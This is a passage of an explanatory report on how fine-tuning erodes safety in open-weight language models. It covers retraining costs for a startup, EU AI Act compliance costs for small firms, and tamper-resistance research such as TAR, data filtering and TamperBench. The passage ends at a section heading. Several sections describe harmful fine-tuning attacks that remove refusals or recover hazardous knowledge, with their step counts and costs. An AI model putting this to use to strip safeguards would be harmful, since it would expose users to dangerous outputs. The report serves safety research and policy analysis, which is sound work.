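Suppose the startup fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 customer-service dialogues, finds that refusals have weakened, and retrains with safety examples as 10% of the mixture. It has to add 1,111 of them (10,000 ÷ 0.9 − 10,000). The estimates below rest on three assumptions:

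- Every example contains 764 tokens, the average that Vishnubhotla and colleagues report for a general instruction dataset. Refusals are often shorter.
- The model goes through the data three times. Without safety examples this takes 14.5 hours, the time Tan and colleagues needed to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on an A6000, a professional graphics card.
- An hour costs $6.88, the price of the faster H100, so the dollar figures are probably too high.

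| | Dialogues only | With safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 10,000 | 11,111 |
| Tokens per pass | 7.6 million | 8.5 million |
| Tokens in three passes | 22.9 million | 25.5 million |
| Training time | 14.5 hours | 16.1 hours |
| Computing cost | $100 | $111 |

The safety examples add 1.6 hours and $11 to a run. Tan and colleagues measured 2.2 extra hours for Lisa, an older method that also uses safety data during training, so the true figure may be somewhat higher. The startup can reuse the examples for all 17 releases in a year as long as it keeps the same original model, so the extra training costs about $190 a year. Testing a repaired version with 3,000 prompts costs another $37.

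Checking the examples costs more than training on them. Reading all 1,111 at a minute each would take 18.5 hours and cost about $930 at $50 an hour. The startup could avoid most of that cost with Zhang and colleagues' single-example repair, but someone would still have to check how the repaired model responds to customers.

### What small teams lack even when computing is cheap

Small fine-tuners may first lack good safety data. Of the four models that Fang and colleagues tested, only OLMo2 came with its original training data. On that model, the safety examples they generated worked as well as the originals, with harmful rates of 0.50% and 0.60%, so a team can sometimes manage without the developer's data. Public datasets are a riskier substitute. Training on BeaverTails, a well-known one, raised Llama-3-8B's harmful rate to 31.6%, about five times the rate with no safety data, even though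 the researchers had removed answers labelled unsafe. Some repair methods also require a copy of the model from before its safety training. These include SafeLoRA and *CSULoRA* (2026), a newer method that tries to preserve more of what the adapter learned. A fine-tuner can use them only if the upstream developer has released that copy.

Small teams also don't know exactly which requests the upstream developer meant the model to refuse. Examples extracted from a model show roughly what it refuses, but not the policy behind the refusals. Fang and colleagues list as a failure a case in which Llama-3 accepted a request to describe a murder scene for a crime novel. A startup that sells writing software would want its model to write that scene. If it copied the method without reading the examples, it could train its product to refuse such requests from novelists.

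Spotting such mistakes takes staff who can tell when a model refuses too many harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), safety training on harmful prompts alone made a model with 8 billion parameters refuse 32–36% of plain harmless prompts. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts written to look like attacks cut this to 14–17%, but the success rate of attacks on one benchmark rose from 2–3% to 5–8%. Copying this approach would double the startup's extra training to about 3.2 hours. Someone there would also have to decide how many more harmful answers to accept in return for fewer refusals of harmless requests.

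A team can also misread its safety test results and repair a model that isn't dangerous. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered harmful requests with a single letter, and that the automated judge labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. The university group, which trains on medical exam questions, could easily make this mistake. Reading a few dozen flagged answers would reveal the problem.

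### Loss of usefulness in different languages

Safety training reduces usefulness more in some languages than in others. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four released models with copies whose refusals had been removed by abliteration. They asked both versions harmless questions that sound dangerous, in English and five other languages, and had an AI judge choose the more helpful answer. The more often the judge preferred the abliterated copy, the more safety training had reduced the original model's usefulness.

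For Gemma-3, the judge's preference for that copy averaged 19.3 percentage points higher in the other languages than in English. The gap was 10.9 points for Qwen2.5 and only 0.6 for Llama-3.3. Differences in answer length explained part of the gaps for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, which shrank to 13.3 and 8.0 points when Yoon and colleagues compared only answers of similar length. Outright refusals explained only some of the loss, because the safety-trained models also gave less detailed and less practical answers.

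Qwen3 showed the reverse, with a loss 10.3 points smaller outside English. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to safety training that often didn't work in other languages, so users got more helpful answers but less protection. They saw a similar pattern when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model themselves, using safety examples only in English. The version without safety training scored 57.9% against the safety-trained one in English, but an average of 41.6% in four other languages.

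A small fine-tuner is likely to be in the same position, because English safety data is the easiest to find. If the startup repairs its model with English examples and then serves shops in Thailand, it will learn little from an English test about harmful answers or needless refusals in Thai. It would need test prompts in Thai and someone who can read the replies.

### How well repairs hold outside their original tests

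Repairs often perform much worse when other researchers test them. Zhang and colleagues reported that Llama-3.1-8B gave no harmful answers after their single-example repair. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) fully fine-tuned the same model on three harmful datasets and tested this and other existing repairs on a benchmark kept out of training. With the single-example repair, the model answered safely 100% of the time after training on one dataset, 67% after another and 13% after the third. Without any repair, the rate for the third dataset was 11%.

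Success also depended on the mix of training data. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on ordinary tasks mixed with harmful examples, SafeDelta, a relative of SafeLoRA, restored safe answers to 98% of prompts, but it restored only 12–18% after purely harmful training. Li and colleagues' own method, which trains a reusable correction against increasingly damaged copies of the original model, achieved 94–100% across all these tests with Llama and a newer Qwen model. Like the first results for the single-example repair, however, these results come from the method's inventors.

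These tests are harsher than anything the startup should face, since its dialogues contain no deliberately harmful examples. Repairs can also fall short in milder conditions. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports that realignment undoes only part of the damage, and that further safety training can make a model with robust safeguards less safe. The startup should therefore test the repaired model again, with prompts not used in the repair.

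General safety examples may also miss the harm most relevant to a business. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes four models that handled private information badly after fine-tuning on acceptable examples from research settings. Adding general safety examples, even four times as many as the task examples, did not reliably fix the problem. Customer-service dialogues could similarly teach the startup's model to disclose order details to unverified callers, because the agents in the dialogues rightly share those details with the customers who placed the orders. The startup would have to write its own examples of refusing unverified callers, because public safety datasets don't contain its rules for verifying customers.

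## Why do compliance costs weigh more on small teams?

The startup can test its models for roughly $8,800 to $15,100 a year and add safety examples to every training run for about $190 more. Proving this to a regulator costs extra, because it requires documents, written procedures, auditors and often a lawyer. A company of five needs many of the same things as a company of five hundred, so the cost takes up a much larger share of its income.

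### Making a model safe and proving it

Much of the debate about compliance costs still relies on figures from 2021, when the European Commission was drafting the EU's AI Act. The Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that assesses students. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the cost of compliance for the Commission in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. They listed the tasks that each planned requirement would create, estimated the hours and purchases involved, and arrived at €29,277 for an average system that cost €170,000 to develop.

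About €21,300 of that would pay for work on the system itself, such as making it accurate and robust, checking its training data and letting people oversee it. The other €8,000 would pay for keeping records and informing users. The division is rough, since checking training data also produces paperwork.

Certification costs extra. A company could pay €16,800–23,000 to have an approved outside auditor (a "notified body" in EU law) examine a single product. Or it could set up a quality management system, which is written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products, and have the auditor approve that. Renda and colleagues estimate that a company of 100 people would pay €193,000–330,000 to set up the system and certify a first product, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it, most of which is one full-time salary.

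A company that updates its product often would probably need the second option, because certifying another product costs relatively little once the company's procedures are approved. If each of the startup's 17 releases a year required its own examination, the startup would pay €286,000–391,000 annually.

These estimates leave out two expenses that matter a lot to a small team. The first is outside legal advice, which small firms buy more often because they have no lawyers of their own. A startup may need it just to learn whether its product is high-risk. In the Commission's 2020 public consultation, at least 74 of 408 position papers called its definition of "high-risk" unclear or in need of improvement.

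Compliance also causes delay. French and Dutch security certificates, which Renda and colleagues used as a comparison, take two to three months to obtain, long enough for the startup to miss about four releases. *Making digital regulation work* estimates that a company needs 6 to 12 months to implement a single technical standard, and European standards bodies were planning about 35 for the AI Act.

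Fine-tuners also have to document a model they didn't build. Renda and colleagues considered a company that buys an AI system and retrains it on its own data. They expected an auditor to inspect both the original training data and the new data, but few fine-tuners have access to the original data. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief based on interviews, reports that companies building high-risk systems have particular trouble getting compliance information when they use open-source models.

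### The same bill for a startup and a large firm

A fixed cost stays the same however much a company sells. Renda and colleagues assumed that half the cost of setting up and auditing a quality management system is fixed and the other half rises with the number of staff. They treated the yearly maintenance as entirely fixed. Their formula for companies of up to 100 people is:

total cost = fixed cost + variable cost × (staff ÷ 100)

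For a company with no quality management system, the first-year fixed cost is €167,100–235,625. The variable cost rises in proportion to headcount and is €97,300–165,825 for 100 employees. The five-person startup would therefore pay about €172,000–244,000 in total, or €34,400–48,800 per employee. A company of 100 would pay €264,400–401,450, or about €2,600–4,000 per employee.

The underlying figures came from one expert at Philips, who described a medical-device company of 100 people. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at an expert workshop found these figures the most realistic. The even split between fixed and variable costs is an assumption, so the result for five people is much less certain than the result for 100.

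The table below applies the lower fixed cost to two companies with assumed revenues. Each sells one high-risk product and has no quality management system.

| | Startup | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | €600,000 | €60 million |
| First-year bill | €167,100 | €167,100 |
| Share of revenue | 27.9% | 0.28% |
| Bill in each later year | €71,400 | €71,400 |
| Share of revenue | 11.9% | 0.12% |

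If the startup normally keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, its profit is €60,000 a year, and the maintenance alone would push it into a loss. The large firm would pay more than the table shows, because it has more staff to train and more complex operations. But even a first-year bill ten times as high would be only 2.8% of its revenue, and it could use the same procedures for other products.

Complying with the final Act costs many companies less than this example suggests. Of the stand-alone uses it lists as high-risk, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently involve a notified body. A startup selling software to assess students could check its own compliance. Without the outside audits and reviews, its first-year bill falls to about €124,000, which is still 21% of its revenue.

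Such costs can also protect established companies from competition. Renda and colleagues expected the set-up cost to deter newcomers more than companies that had already paid it. Some interviewees said they might avoid regulated products altogether.

### The dispute over the 2021 figures

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, drew much larger numbers from the same study. Haataja and Bryson call the center a US lobbyist in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* also puts the cost to a small business with one high-risk product at up to €400,000, which would be about 40% of profits for a business with a turnover of €10 million.

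CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the original study, disputes the €31 billion total in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). It argues that the total wrongly applies a 17% compliance cost to all AI spending, although the study assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk. The total also includes the cost of work that companies would do anyway, such as checking that a product is accurate. Renda and colleagues' own yearly estimates for the EU add up to €4.4 billion for 2021–2025, including certification.

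CEPS's criticism of the €400,000 figure is weaker, because Renda and colleagues do the same calculation that CEPS suggests Mueller did. They add the highest set-up cost to a year's maintenance and get €401,450 for a company of 100 people. The figure is therefore a fair upper limit for the first year of a company that starts with no quality management system, but it is misleading as a typical cost, and most of it would not recur.

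The inflated figures still circulate. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), written for the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, says that a company of 50 would face initial costs of €320,000–600,000 and then up to €150,000 a year. It cites the 2021 study for the €320,000, but that study's highest estimate for a company of 50 is €319,000, including the first year's maintenance. The €600,000 comes from a 2025 German AI Association study and appears to include €300,000 of yearly operating costs. Bonefeld-Dahl also puts the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year, which matches Renda and colleagues' upper estimate for the whole world in 2025. Their figure for Europe was €726 million.

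Even the 2026 figures are forecasts, because the high-risk rules don't yet apply. The evidence from companies so far is mostly individual accounts. Bonefeld-Dahl describes a manufacturer whose production line kept stopping at night because animals set off its safety barriers. The company developed an AI camera to tell animals from people, but abandoned the project after looking at the Act's requirements. This account shows that expected costs can stop a useful product, but not how often this happens.

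None of these estimates covers the Act's separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, which apply to a fine-tuner only if it modifies a model heavily enough.

### What companies spent on the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018, gives some evidence of how a broad digital law affects small companies. Renda and colleagues collected six estimates of its cost, which vary widely. In a 2019 survey of small businesses, 51% had spent between €1,000 and €50,000, and 18% had spent more. A 2020 report by DataGrail, which sells privacy software, found that 74% of small and medium-sized companies had spent more than $100,000. In a 2018 survey in Dublin, nine in ten small and medium-sized companies had spent €5,000, while more than four in ten larger ones had spent over €20,000.

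Differences in who answered and what they counted probably explain much of the disagreement. The Dublin figures fit the idea of a fixed cost. A company of ten that spends €5,000 pays €500 per employee, while a company of 200 that spends €20,000 pays €100. Another of the six estimates, by the consultancy Sia Partners, can't be used to test that idea because it gives a flat £300–450 per employee. At that rate the startup would pay only about €1,650–2,475.

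The comparison with fine-tuning is loose. The GDPR applies to almost any business with customer records, while the AI Act's heaviest duties apply to few businesses. A company can also keep the same privacy procedures for years, but a fine-tuner has to test every new version of its model. And a survey of spending can't show whether companies closed, attracted less investment or lost customers to larger rivals. Renda and colleagues accept that the GDPR kept some small foreign companies out of the European market, but they warn against overstating the likely effect of the AI Act.

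### The case for holding small firms to the same standard

Most fine-tuners would never face a six-figure bill. The Commission expected only 5–15% of AI systems to be high-risk, and the startup's customer-service assistant and the hobbyist's role-playing adapter would not normally qualify. A light duty, such as running a standard test and publishing the result, would take either developer some hours of work and a few dollars per version.

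Compliance may also help a small company sell. A hospital or bank that has never heard of a startup has little reason to trust what the startup says about its own model, so an independent certificate could be worth more to the startup than to a famous competitor. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) lists competitive advantage for responsible businesses among the aims of its reforms, though this isn't evidence that compliance increases sales.

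The moral argument for equal treatment is stronger. If a faulty program fails a student who deserved to pass, the student loses as much whether five people or five thousand built it. A small team may be more likely to make the mistake, because it has fewer people to check the work.

The number of people affected still matters when a regulator decides how much proof of safety to demand. A €167,100 compliance bill comes to €1,671 per user for a product with 100 users and 17 cents for one with a million. Unless a single failure could be catastrophic, this difference is a good reason to let small producers prove safety more cheaply, but not to let them sell a less safe product.

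### Relief for small firms in EU law

EU law now takes roughly this approach. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, says that a company's quality management should be proportionate to its size. Every provider must still meet the "degree of rigour and the level of protection" needed to comply.

The regulation also postpones the high-risk rules. They were due to apply from August 2026, but now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The main relief for smaller companies is as follows:

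- **Documentation:** Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.
- **Quality management:** The original Act let companies with fewer than ten employees meet some requirements in a simplified way. The amendment extends this to all small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises, so a startup partly owned by a larger company may not qualify.
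- **Larger companies:** Some relief, including the simplified form, now also covers "small mid-caps". According to ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), these have fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million.
- **Fines:** For most breaches, the maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and now small mid-caps, it is whichever is lower.

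The cap on fines makes enforcement harder. For the startup with €600,000 in revenue, the 3% cap is €18,000, far less than a year's compliance would cost. An authority could also take its product off the market, which is the more serious threat.

Other measures may help fine-tuners less than they appear to. The EU's AI Office may open a sandbox, a supervised programme for developing and testing systems before release, with priority for smaller companies. But it would accept only systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, or systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A startup that builds on someone else's model would usually have to apply to a national sandbox, which each country must have running by August 2027.

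The amendment also strengthens the right to information. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share technical documents, disclose known limitations and give access for testing. The provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A fine-tuner may therefore need to read the terms of several models before choosing one.

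Estimates of the savings are uncertain. eeNews Europe's *EU digital package promises €155B in savings* reports that simpler documentation should save small, medium-sized and small mid-cap companies a combined €225 million a year. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the savings estimates for the wider reform package overly simplistic and one-sided. The actual savings will depend largely on how short the Commission makes the new form and whether a five-person company can complete it without a lawyer.

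## Can the original developer make safety survive fine-tuning?

So far, the original developer can make safety survive fine-tuning only partly. Developers can keep some kinds of dangerous knowledge out of a model so thoroughly that long fine-tuning runs fail to add it. Refusals are much harder to protect. In the broadest comparison to date, determined attackers can still remove them from every hardened model, although a few methods reduce the accidental damage that matters most to small fine-tuners.

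A safeguard that survives fine-tuning would protect every derivative of a model at once, saving much of the work that hobbyists, university groups and startups now repeat when they each test and repair their own models. Tamper resistance is researchers' term for the degree to which a model's safeguards survive later changes to its parameters.

### The aim in mathematical terms

The developer wants harmful behaviour to stay low after any modification within a given budget, without making the model less useful. In symbols, the developer looks for parameters θ that

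minimise [ max H(m(θ)) over all m in M(B) ], subject to U(θ) ≥ U₀ − δ

- θ stands for the parameters the developer releases.
- m is a modification, such as a fine-tuning run, and m(θ) is the resulting model.
- M(B) contains every modification that someone could make with a budget B of training steps, computing time or money.
- H measures harmful behaviour, for example the share of harmful requests the model answers. The "max" picks out the modification that does the most damage.
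- U measures usefulness, U₀ is the usefulness of the model without the extra protection, and δ is the loss the developer will accept.

The attacker's budget has to be limited, because anyone with enough computing power could train an unsafe model from scratch. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who has full access to the parameters but can run only about 500 training steps. (Each step adjusts the parameters once, using a small batch of examples.) The condition on usefulness rules out the trivial solution of replacing the parameters with random noise.

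Fine-tuners need something else that the formula omits. The model must still learn new tasks easily, or nobody will want to build on it.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues' method, Tampering Attack Resistance or TAR, repeatedly attacks the model during training and adjusts it to withstand the attacks. Nobody can try every modification in M(B), so TAR replaces the worst case with an average over the attacks it simulates:

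minimise λ₁ · E[R(m(θ))] + λ₂ · K(θ)

R measures how far a simulated attack m has weakened the safeguard, and E is the average over those attacks. K measures lost usefulness as the model's error in predicting ordinary text plus ‖h(θ) − h(θ₀)‖², the squared change in the model's internal activity on that text since this training began. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much usefulness the developer gives up for resistance.

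To protect a model against misuse in biology, TAR works as follows:

1. The developer adds an ordinary safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues train the model so that text about hazardous biology produces random internal activity, which leaves it unable to answer questions on the subject.
2. The program simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps, often on the hazardous text itself.
3. At several points during the attack, it measures R on hazardous text that the attack did not use.
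4. It calculates how to change the parameters to reduce R, then applies that change to the model as it was before the attack. An exact calculation would have to trace the effect of each change through all 64 steps, so the program treats the shift caused by the attack as fixed.
5. It calculates a second change from ordinary text, to reduce K.
6. It adds the two changes together, using the weights λ₁ and λ₂, updates the model and starts again. Tamirisa and colleagues repeat this 750 times.

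The choice of R makes a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for predicting hazardous text badly after an attack, its errors rose sharply in the first steps of the attack and then quickly fell again. They had more success rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked model gives every possible next word a similar probability. With this choice of R, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

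They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that test expert knowledge related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. The table gives the percentage of biology questions answered correctly, where random guessing would score 25%. RMU is an earlier method for removing knowledge from a trained model.

| | Hazardous biology before attack | Hazardous biology after attack (average of 26 attacks) | Other subjects before attack |
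|---|---|---|---|
| No extra protection | 70.5 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 64.9 | 65.8 |
| TAR | 28.1 | 35.2 | 54.7 |

RMU hid the hazardous knowledge, but fine-tuning could recover it. TAR prevented fine-tuning from recovering most of it, but lowered the model's score on other subjects by 12.6 points. With a lower λ₁, TAR preserved more usefulness but gave less protection. The model scored 62.5% on other subjects and, after the attacks, 39.9% on hazardous biology.

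TAR did much less to protect refusals, which ordinary fine-tuning tends to weaken. After five kinds of harmful fine-tuning, 72.5% of attempts to get harmful answers from the original Llama model succeeded, compared with 63.9% for the TAR version. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

Because TAR trains against particular attacks, unfamiliar ones can succeed. One such type of attack raised the score on hazardous biology to 58.7% until Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of it to the training, which brought the score down to 29.7%. The developer can make such corrections only before release, while attackers can keep looking for new methods afterwards. Protection was also consistent only in shorter attacks of 500 steps. At 1,000 steps, it varied with the order of the attacker's training examples.

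### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the pre-training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on the full dataset and others on filtered versions.

The filter has two stages. A simple program first searches every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and accepts about 92% of pre-training documents without further checks. A small AI model then checks the rest and discards those it classifies as hazardous. The strictest version skips this second check and discards everything the blocklist catches, including many harmless documents.

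Filtering the training data used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. It took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, which would cost roughly $20,000 at Amazon's list price. That is cheap for a company that trains models from scratch, but a fine-tuner can't use this method because the model has already learned from the data.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. This was over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

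However, filtering left several gaps:

- **Information in the prompt:** The filtered models could answer questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A model connected to a search engine could therefore find what it never learned.
- **Harmful behaviour that needs no special knowledge:** O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content. These models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.
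- **Combined attacks:** Adding a second safeguard stopped the models from using dangerous passages in the prompt, but no combination of safeguards withstood every attack.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in only a few documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything. Filtering would therefore not keep the startup's model from losing its refusals. It would still make some of the worst consequences less likely, because a model without refusals can't provide a recipe it never learned. But it would not stop a customer-service assistant from encouraging self-harm or revealing another customer's order.

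The experiment was also limited to models that were weaker than other open-weight models of their size, had no training as chatbots and answered only test questions. One form of filtering proved ineffective for a leading model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review of research on open-weight model safety by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026). They suspect that the details of the filter matter a great deal, but developers rarely publish them.

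### How hardened models perform in broader tests

Developers of safeguards often report that their methods withstand thousands of training steps. Casper and colleagues report that the best of these methods have lasted only several hundred steps when tested by other researchers. The longer-lasting methods usually made the model less knowledgeable or less fluent.

TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues' toolkit for measuring tamper resistance, gives the broadest comparison. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They modified each model in nine ways: two kinds of benign fine-tuning, six kinds of malicious fine-tuning, and one attack that alters the model's internal activity while it runs. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1 without much loss of general ability.

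TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to about 0.76, but the resulting model was barely usable. It answered 18% of questions correctly on a difficult general-knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the original model. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but the TAR model still scored only 24% under more lenient marking.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven hardening methods themselves, each to three models. Four changed average harmfulness after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on the two chat models. Two others cut the Llama models' general-knowledge scores to between 7% and 9%, and attackers could still make those models harmful. The seventh, TAR, reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Larger models without hardening did no better, with Qwen3-32B scoring 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93 after harmful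 LoRA training.

TamperBench did not test pre-training filters, so the 10,000-step result comes only from the team that built the filter. Even 10,000 steps may not deter an attacker for long. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack took 17 hours on two H200s, which are more powerful than H100s. At the H100's hourly list price, that would cost about $230. Casper and colleagues suggest that attacks of thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars.

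Good training data may be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP questions and accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they cover only a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much this would hinder a real attacker.

### Whether weak safeguards still prevent accidents

A startup that fine-tunes a model on customer-service conversations isn't trying to defeat its safeguards. In the formula, ordinary fine-tuning runs like this are a small part of M(B), the set of all possible modifications. A safeguard can therefore fail against the most damaging modification in the set and still hold against nearly all the ordinary ones, so a method that an expert can break may still be useful to small fine-tuners.

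But the protection isn't automatic. The evidence from ordinary fine-tuning is mixed:

| Safeguard | Ordinary training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered pre-training data (O'Brien and colleagues) | Encyclopedia articles | Hazardous knowledge did not increase |
| Circuit breaking (O'Brien and colleagues) | Encyclopedia articles | Hazardous knowledge soon returned |
| TAR (Tamirisa and colleagues) | Economics texts | Score on hazardous biology rose from 28.1% to 30.1% |
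| CRL (Hossain and colleagues) | Benign fine-tuning data | Harmfulness averaged 0.26, compared with 0.35 without the safeguard |

Circuit breaking trains a finished model so that harmful topics scramble its internal activity. It failed even though nobody was attacking it, so some safeguards are too fragile to survive ordinary use. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) collects several explanations for why safety training after pre-training is so fragile. This training mostly changes the first few words of an answer and depends on a small fraction of the model's neurons. Ordinary fine-tuning can easily disturb both, even when the data contains no harmful examples.

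The result for TAR is encouraging, but the test was mild. The economics training used a learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment) that was a tenth of the rate in one of the paper's biology attacks. A startup that uses a higher learning rate might do more damage to the model's safety.

The result for CRL is the most relevant to small fine-tuners because it concerns refusals. CRL extends circuit breaking by training the model to separate harmful and harmless requests more clearly in its internal activity. It did not reduce harmfulness after malicious attacks, which averaged 0.85 with and without it. After benign fine-tuning, it reduced harmfulness by about a quarter and left general knowledge intact. Both averages reflect bad cases, so a typical run should do less damage. But this is one method on one model, and the startup would still have to repair a model that scored 0.26.

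A weaker attack in the same study gives some further support. Hossain and colleagues limited the training to 64 steps and made only 2% of the data harmful. This is closer to carelessly missing 200 bad examples in a set of 10,000 customer conversations than to a serious attack. Booster, a method that trains a model to change less in response to harmful examples, cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B but only to 0.41 from the same starting point on the base version of Llama-3-8B. The researchers had tuned Booster's settings for this kind of attack. Under the full-strength attack, harmfulness rose to at least 0.82 on every model.

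The startup's training would also last much longer than 64 steps. Three passes through 10,000 conversations, in batches of 16, take 1,875 steps. That also exceeds the 500 steps for which TAR gave consistent protection, although a step on harmless conversations should do less damage than a step on harmful text.

Changing what a model learns in pre-training may protect its behaviour as well as its knowledge. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) examines how discussion of AI in the pre-training text affects a model's later behaviour. The models kept the good behaviour they learned this way even after substantial further training to improve their abilities. This contrasts with the failure of toxicity filters and suggests that developers may need to add good examples as well as remove bad ones. So far the evidence comes from one training set-up.

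Even a fairly good safeguard would save the startup little money, because the startup would still have to test each version to see whether the safeguard had held, and the computing for a repair is already cheap. The safeguard would mainly help people who use models whose makers never test them, such as the hobbyist's role-playing adapter. If it prevented half of all accidental failures, it would help those users without requiring the hobbyist to do anything.

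### Whether hardened models are harder to adapt

A hardened model is of little use to a fine-tuner if it no longer learns well. Tamirisa and colleagues found that hardened models could still learn from economics texts. Training raised the biology-protected model's score on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, and that of a version protected against chemical weapons use from 58.6% to 62.8%. They did not report how much the original Llama model would have gained from the same texts.

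Tamirisa and colleagues also warn that a fine-tuned TAR model may perform poorly if the training data contains material from the protected field. The university group could run into this problem because medical exam questions cover infectious disease, and some may resemble the text that TAR teaches a model to handle badly. The group might then get a worse medical model without knowing why.

Filtering pre-training data could cause a similar difficulty. A laboratory with a legitimate interest in virology would start from a model that contains little information about the subject, and the resistance to fine-tuning that hinders an attacker would also slow the laboratory's own training. This would hardly matter to the startup, whose customers ask about deliveries and refunds.

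Several hardening methods also make the model worse before anyone fine-tunes it. Two of them cut Llama's general-knowledge scores below 10%, though this may be an unfair test of one, T-Vaccine. Its inventors measured usefulness only after fine-tuning on a particular task, so they may not have intended the model for general use before then. Still, a startup comparing models would probably reject one that had lost most of its general knowledge.

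Better settings can reduce the loss. When Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the drop in general knowledge shrank from 14 points to 8. But developers have little commercial reason to accept even a small drop, since fine-tuners can choose a rival's unprotected model. Casper and colleagues likewise say that companies have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards.

### Testing how a model responds to fine-tuning before release

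A developer that can't stop fine-tuning from making a model unsafe can still measure how dangerous the model could become. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for misuse in biology and cybersecurity and compared the results with other open and closed models. This kind of test shows what a capable attacker could do with the model, which ordinary tests of the released version can't.

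Few developers report anything similar. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3. Only the gpt-oss documentation described tests under harmful fine-tuning, and none of the ten mentioned training for tamper resistance. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Some developers may have done more than they reported. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public documents that leading open-weight developers had comprehensively tested how their models behave once the safeguards are removed.

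Attitudes may be changing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) calls testing under harmful fine-tuning a necessary step before releasing a powerful open-weight model. The framework carries some weight because one of the two organisations behind it is Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. Z.AI's GLM-4.5 was among the nine model families whose developers reported no such tests. For GLM-5.3, released in 2026, the company first let selected security partners evaluate the model, then offered it as an online service, and published the parameters only after completing its safety evaluations.

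Tse and colleagues recognise accidental loss of safety as a risk, but the tests they recommend mostly concern deliberate misuse. A startup would learn more from tests of how fine-tuning on ordinary data affects the model's safety. The developer could, for example, fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on 20 common types of dataset, repeat each run three times with different random seeds, and give each of the 60 models 3,000 test prompts. At the prices used for the startup, about $100 per training run and $37 to test each model, this would cost roughly $8,200. Larger models would cost more, and someone would have to check the flagged answers.

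The developer would need to do this only once per model, however many people built on it. From the results, the hobbyist could learn that role-playing conversations tend to weaken this model's refusals, and the university group could learn which training settings had preserved them. The finished derivative would still need its own test, because the random seed alone can change the outcome considerably.

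## At which point in the supply chain does safety effort achieve most?

Safety effort by the upstream developer usually achieves most against dangers that every derivative model shares, such as willingness to explain how to build a bomb, because thousands of fine-tuners inherit whatever that developer does. When the danger depends on how people use a model, effort achieves most at the company that runs the finished product. That company is often the fine-tuner, but a hobbyist who uploads an adapter runs no product.

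A duty on one party can also change what the others do. A 2026 journal article uses an economic model to show how weak rules aimed only at fine-tuners could leave products less safe than no rules at all.

### Three tests for placing a duty

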